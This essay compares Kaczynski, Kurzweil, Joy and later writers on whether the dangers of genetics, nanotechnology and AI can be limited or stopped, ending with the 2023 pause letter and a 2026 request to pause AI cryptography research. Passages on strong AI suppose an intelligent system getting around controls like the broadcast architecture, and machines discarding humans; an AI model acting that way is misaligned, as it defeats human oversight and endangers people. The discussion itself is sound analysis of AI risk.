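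Kaczynski and Kurzweil both start from the premise that the good and bad parts of technology can't be separated, but they reach opposite conclusions. If the premise is true, people have to accept all of technology or none of it, and the choice depends on whether the good outweighs the bad. Kurzweil thinks it does and Kaczynski disagrees, but the premise doesn't establish who is right. Kurzweil did not strictly need the premise, either. In a letter to Technology Review, printed in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* with a reply by the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he makes the same points about underground research and economic cost without quoting Kaczynski.

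### Whether fine-grained limits can work

The premise conflicts with Kurzweil's own position. If nobody can remove the bad parts of technology, nobody can remove self-replicating nanobots, and the Foresight guideline is futile.

Kurzweil does not address this, but he could give a good answer. Paragraph 121 shows that fields depend on one another, but not that each field depends on every application of the others. Medicine needs chemistry, for example, but not nerve gas. On this view, a limit is workable if little of value depends on what it forbids. Kurzweil's best evidence comes from genetics. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some gene-splicing work and then agreed, at a conference at Asilomar in California, on containment rules and bans on particular experiments. Kurzweil says that scientists had followed the rules strictly for thirty years, with no reported accidents.

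Kaczynski argues in paragraph 133 of the manifesto that laws and ethical codes all break down eventually, while the technology remains available. Thirty years of good conduct among biologists is some evidence against him, though his claim was about permanent protection.

Intentional misuse is the larger problem. Kurzweil concedes that the Foresight rules would probably prevent accidents but that a determined opponent could get around them. He discusses a design called the broadcast architecture, in which each machine must fetch its replication codes from a secure central server. He says someone could modify the machines to keep the codes, and cites how easily people copy protected music. Fine-grained limits therefore restrain careful professionals, but Joy mainly feared people who would ignore such limits. Kurzweil must rely on defences against those people, and he calls the result a race.

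He also estimates how fast the race might be. By his figures, living things contain around 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and one nanobot might contain 10⁶. Runaway nanobots would need to make about 10³⁹ copies to consume all that carbon, which takes 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Even if his biomass figure were wrong by a factor of 100,000, that time would change by less than half an hour. In practice, the machines move slowly and would need weeks to cross the globe. But if they first spread too thinly for anyone to notice, the final destruction could take about ninety minutes.

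A fixed stock of defending nanobots would lose once the attackers outnumbered it. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed placing factories in advance to make defenders that could not copy themselves. Kurzweil thinks this would be enough at first, but that the defenders will eventually have to replicate in the wild. He therefore exempts them from the Foresight rule against such replication, which would allow them to replicate all over the planet. He also exempts probes sent beyond the solar system.

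This is the shield Joy had warned about. Kurzweil replies that nobody would choose to live without an immune system because of the risk of autoimmune disease. The comparison understates the risk, since an autoimmune disease harms one patient and a faulty planetary shield could harm everyone. It also treats the replicators as unavoidable, like germs, when people could do without a shield if nobody built them. Kurzweil thinks preventing their construction is impossible. In the dialogue at the end of his chapter, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker makes the defenders copy themselves without end, and Kurzweil's character answers that "we'll have to be careful about that".

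### Strong AI

Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean artificial intelligence at or above the human level. He expected nanobots to end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI to end the danger from hostile nanobots. He considers strong AI itself the greatest of the three dangers, but offers no further technology to end that danger.

Kurzweil says the broadcast architecture would fail against strong AI because it works only on machines too unintelligent to get around it. He discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was studying how to build "friendly AI" that would stay friendly to people and support their values even after it could rewrite its own design. Yudkowsky held that its makers had to avoid any unrecoverable error the first time, since nobody could recall such a system. Kurzweil found these proposals useful for discussion but thought that no strategy available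 in 2005 could guarantee the result, writing that "inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI."

Kurzweil relies instead on an open free market, in which AI advances in small steps and buyers have to accept each one. He expects AI to share human values because people will merge with it. He recommends promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that AI will reflect them, and admits that this is vague.

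Kurzweil's middle course has very little content when applied to strong AI. For nanotechnology, he can name a dangerous property, replication in the wild, that a factory can do without. The dangerous property of strong AI is intelligence, which is also what makes it useful, so of the GNR technologies it is the one whose good and bad parts are most likely to be inseparable. Kurzweil names no application of strong AI that researchers should give up.

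The market is also a poor safeguard against the danger in the passage. Kaczynski expected people to keep handing decisions to machines because the results were better, and buyers accept products for the same reason. Kaczynski says in paragraph 128 that each technical advance looks desirable by itself, Joy writes of small, sensible advances that add up to great danger, and Kurzweil expects GNR to arrive through hundreds of steps, "each benign in itself". Buyers judge such steps one at a time, so they can accept every one and still end up with an outcome nobody would have chosen.

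Kurzweil's reliance on the market also conflicts with an earlier passage in the same chapter, where he writes that people cannot rely on trial and error to deal with risks to human survival. Releasing a product and waiting to see whether the public accepts it is trial and error, and he proposes little else for strong AI.

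## The dispute over whether technology can be stopped

Kurzweil was willing to leave strong AI to the market partly because he thought nobody could halt its development. If he was right, Joy's proposal and Kaczynski's were both pointless, however great the dangers. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Odds like that are a strong reason to stop development if stopping is possible.

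### Inexorable, but open to choice

At the end of the 1999 dialogue, the reader asks Kurzweil what he recommends. He says that people shouldn't view the advance of technology as just an impersonal, inexorable force. She reminds him that he has called it inexorable himself, under the law of accelerating returns. He replies, "Uh, yes, the advance is inexorable all right," but says people can still choose how to shape technology and channel its direction. He says he has tried to do so in his own work.

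The two statements are compatible if technology's overall advance is inevitable but people can choose how to use it. Kurzweil could not have kept others from developing computers that recognise print, but he could choose to build a reading machine for the blind. Such choices add good uses without removing bad ones, since nothing he built prevented anyone else from using the same technology differently. They also have little effect on the drift into dependence, which comes from the combined effect of many useful products.

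Kurzweil gives several reasons for thinking that the advance of technology cannot be stopped. One is that it consists of many small steps, each with its own justification. In 2005 he estimated that the key features of many technologies were shrinking by a factor of about four per decade in each dimension. At that rate, a part 100 nanometres wide would shrink to less than two nanometres in thirty years, even if nobody set out to create nanotechnology. This shows that there is no obvious place to stop, but people often set limits without one. Governments set speed limits, for example, although no single kilometre per hour makes driving dangerous.

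Kurzweil also says that in a competitive environment, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped together. Companies that fear falling behind might welcome a rule that also held back their competitors. Much then depends on whether they could agree on a rule and check that others were following it, which is harder than Joy hoped but not obviously impossible.

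His remaining reason is that people want the benefits. Earlier in the 1999 book, the reader asks why humanity can't avoid developing self-replicating nanobots. Kurzweil tells her to say that to an old woman with crumbling bones, or to a cancer patient. She answers that bioengineering could treat them instead. He replies that bioengineering is dangerous too, and that nobody will stop it because it is the cutting edge of medical research. He never explains why people need both. If bioengineering can supply the same treatments more safely, the demand for treatment does not make nanobots inevitable.

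Some of Kurzweil's examples suggest that people can at least slow a technology. In 2005 he complained that activists had delayed golden rice by at least five years, and that American regulators added five to ten years to the arrival of new health technologies. He expected useful technologies to overcome such resistance eventually. But by his figures computers improve about a thousandfold in ten years, so delaying one field by a decade while the others continue could determine whether a weapon is developed before the defence against it.

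Kurzweil also recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the US government on nuclear strategy, had put the likelihood of nuclear war at close to 100 percent. He asked who in the 1960s would have predicted forty years without another nuclear explosion outside a test. He was expressing relief, but the example also gives reason to doubt confident predictions that governments can't restrain themselves.

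### Paragraph 180

In paragraph 180 of the manifesto, directly after calling for an end to the system, Kaczynski writes that many people understand what technological progress is doing to them but remain passive because they think it is inevitable. He disagrees: "We think it can be stopped." Kurzweil's long quotation ends six paragraphs earlier, and he did not quote paragraph 180. Kurzweil's readers could take the passage he quoted for a prophecy, although Kaczynski meant it as a reason to act.

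Kurzweil believed that people could direct the development of technology but could not stop it. Kaczynski disagreed on both points. Joy thought that people could stop some technologies and keep the rest.

Kaczynski's precedents were the French and Russian revolutions, which overthrew an old order. Neither revolution stopped technology, and the Soviet Union industrialised very quickly. He took international rivalry seriously and admitted that an attempt to destroy the industrial system could make the more democratic nations fall behind and let dictators dominate the world. He accepted the risk because he thought the difference between democratic and dictatorial industrial societies was small compared with the difference between either of them and a society without industry. That argument is likely to persuade only people who already share his view of industrial life.

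Joy believed that humanity could still change course, but wrote that "we aren't trying yet" and that the last chance to take control was approaching fast. His account of the atomic bomb suggests another reason technology can look unstoppable. At first, fear that Hitler might get the bomb drove the project. After Germany's defeat, some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for continuing. Joy thought the project probably continued because of momentum, since the first test was close. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson as saying that the Americans dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

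If Joy is right, people could have stopped and chose not to. Kurzweil could reply that a technology is unstoppable in practice if even its makers, who understood the danger, carried on. The United States made the next attempt at restraint in 1946, when it proposed international control of nuclear weapons work, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy blamed the failure on American politics and mutual distrust.

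Joy thought stopping should be easier than it had been with the atomic bomb in one respect, because no war was under way. He expected it to be harder in other respects, because companies stood to make a great deal of money from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and because the final step to a self-replicating machine might be small and sudden, unlike the large and difficult last step to the bomb.

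### Weapons, experiments and commercial fields

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, alone and without preconditions. Joy explains that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States concluded it would be safer without them. On that reasoning, a country that stops is better off even if its rivals continue, rather than committing economic suicide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the decision into an international ban.

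The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. This is the best evidence against Joy's example, though Kurzweil mentions Soviet work on modified pathogens only in passing, when he explains why he kept quiet about the subject in his first book. The convention had no inspectors, and an unverified promise won't stop a government that still wants a weapon, even if other governments give it up because they no longer think it useful.

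The convention also placed little burden on industry. Companies could still make vaccines, and biologists could still study disease. In Kurzweil's terms, this was fine-grained relinquishment, because governments gave up one use of biology, not the whole field. The convention is therefore a weak precedent for Joy's broader idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge.

The pause on gene-splicing before the Asilomar conference comes closer to that idea because it stopped research. The biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg proposed it, and it lasted ten months. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that more such "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might be needed from time to time, so he accepted that scientists can stop on purpose. The pause is good evidence that a small profession can postpone an experiment. But the biologists stopped so that they could continue safely, and genetic engineering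 went on to become a large industry, so the pause is not evidence that anyone can close a field.

A less famous case in the same chapter may be a harder test. Transplant surgeons had agreed to a moratorium on transplanting certain animal organs into people, for fear of introducing viruses similar to HIV, even though patients were dying for lack of organs. Kurzweil thought the moratorium might lead to deaths and reported a proposal to replace it with guidelines.

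None of these cases involves a whole commercial field, which is what GNR had become. Genetically engineered crops are a closer comparison. While activists were delaying golden rice, the industry kept growing, and Joy reports that engineered crops already accounted for more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn.

### The first replies to Joy

Max More, a philosopher who wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, attacked Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He therefore called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing it would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, since they had spread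 even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

That precedent is less one-sided than More suggests. Nuclear weapons did spread, but to fewer than ten countries in more than half a century, and many countries that could have built them chose not to. Whether this limited spread counts as failure depends on how much damage a single violator can do. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers so far, but a single release of runaway nanobots might end it.

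More's better argument is that if only responsible people stop, the technology passes to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because believers give up little and might gain an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be a good bet if people gave up little and it greatly reduced the risk of extinction. More thinks that it would deprive billions of people of cures and has practically no chance of working worldwide.

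More wanted open societies to develop the dangerous technologies faster and use them for defence, since fine-grained limits would not bind hostile developers either. His position is consistent, but it would speed up the race both sides feared. More also admitted that the dispute was not only about facts. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate".

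The writers George Gilder and Richard Vigilante doubted that the dangers were real. Kurzweil defended Joy against them, as he had against other sceptics. His own argument for heavy spending on defences depended on the dangers being real.

Most early writers on AI risk thought a general ban would fail. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible to prevent. He suggested that people instead try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come first. This makes the dispute over inevitability somewhat less important, because people can change the order even if they can't change which technologies eventually arrive. In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed plans that required everyone's cooperation, since a single defector could ruin them. By 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training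 the most powerful AI systems, because he had come to think the alternatives were worse.

### Kaczynski's later attack on Kurzweil

Kaczynski kept writing in prison and eventually criticized Kurzweil by name. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) mocked the "techies" who expected to live for centuries and guide technology towards utopia. One of his targets was Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found and which promised to help people "shape the advances" of technology.

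Kaczynski argues that governments, corporations and other "self-propagating systems" compete for power. A system that gives up an advantage for a humane purpose tends to lose to one that doesn't, so natural selection leaves the systems that put their own survival first. In his view, no one can guide the process as a whole, because anyone who tries is also competing.

He then asks why such systems would keep people alive. These systems now look after many people who are of no use to them, including the old and the severely disabled, but he says they do this because they still need the majority, who would resent being discarded in turn. That reason disappears once machines make the necessary technical decisions better than people do. The machines would only have to do the useful work at a lower cost than people, who need food, housing, medical care and sleep, and would not have to understand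 music or hold a conversation.

Kaczynski expects merging with machines to fail for the same reason. A hybrid would keep its biological part only as long as that part was useful enough to justify maintaining it, and would lose love, compassion and the desire for freedom wherever they got in the way. Kurzweil's forecasts make this objection harder to dismiss. If the biological part of a mind supplies only a thousandth of its computing capacity, removing it would eliminate the need to maintain it and barely reduce the mind's performance.

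This argument is much darker than the one Kurzweil quoted, which allowed for an elite of good shepherds and left out competition. By 2016 Kaczynski relied mainly on competition. He argued that it would eliminate the good shepherds, since an elite that spends resources on a useless population will lose to one that does not.

Competition doesn't always work as he describes. Companies compete fiercely, but in most countries they can't use slave labour, because governments enforce laws against it. Natural selection favours ruthlessness only where nobody punishes it. His argument is therefore weaker within a well-governed country and stronger between countries, which have no government above them.

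If Kaczynski is right that nobody can steer technology, his argument also undermines his own remedy, because it gives a reason to doubt that anyone can stop technology for good. If industrial society collapsed and one region rebuilt its industry, that region could overpower all the others. By Kaczynski's own principle, the societies that gave up technology would disappear.

### Kurzweil and the 2023 pause letter

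In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Kurzweil did not sign it. He said that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical and that anyone who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that refused. He also pointed to the benefits of AI in medicine, education and energy.

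This was a more careful version of the argument about economic suicide. He treated the pause as a coordination problem, which people can sometimes solve, and did not appeal to a law that makes progress unstoppable. His complaint about vagueness fits what he wrote in 2005, when he accepted well-defined, targeted moratoriums. That standard is harder to meet for AI than it was for the Asilomar biologists, who could name the experiments that worried them, because one general AI model may design drugs, write software and plan an attack.

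No leading company paused in response to the letter. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and again devoted a chapter to the dangers.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to people who spoke to The New York Times.

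VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had told the government they could plausibly break the encryption that protects the internet if they used enough computing power, though they had not done so. He writes that Google had told the government of similar but lesser progress, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused. On 7 December, Abdullahi (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* that the NSA was still considering limits.

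On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that announced no pause. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that the companies would not publish their methods, and Ma reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) that they had restricted access to the research.

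A mathematical weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, unlike a biological weapon, which exists only if someone builds it. A company that stops looking therefore leaves the flaw for someone else to find. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, made a similar argument in an essay that week. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

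That argument matches Kurzweil's own. But he and Joy both expected dangerous knowledge to spread to many small groups, and in this case it came from a few companies with expensive computers. The government could influence those companies through a few private conversations, which would not have worked with thousands of college laboratories. It had no such influence over a laboratory in China, and the companies themselves pointed out that other countries have labs too.

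Secrecy can still be useful if people can use the delay to protect themselves. Here they can, because the replacement standards already exist. Even if a foreign laboratory eventually finds the same weaknesses, a year's delay would protect any bank, hospital or government that had replaced its old encryption by then. It would not protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored.
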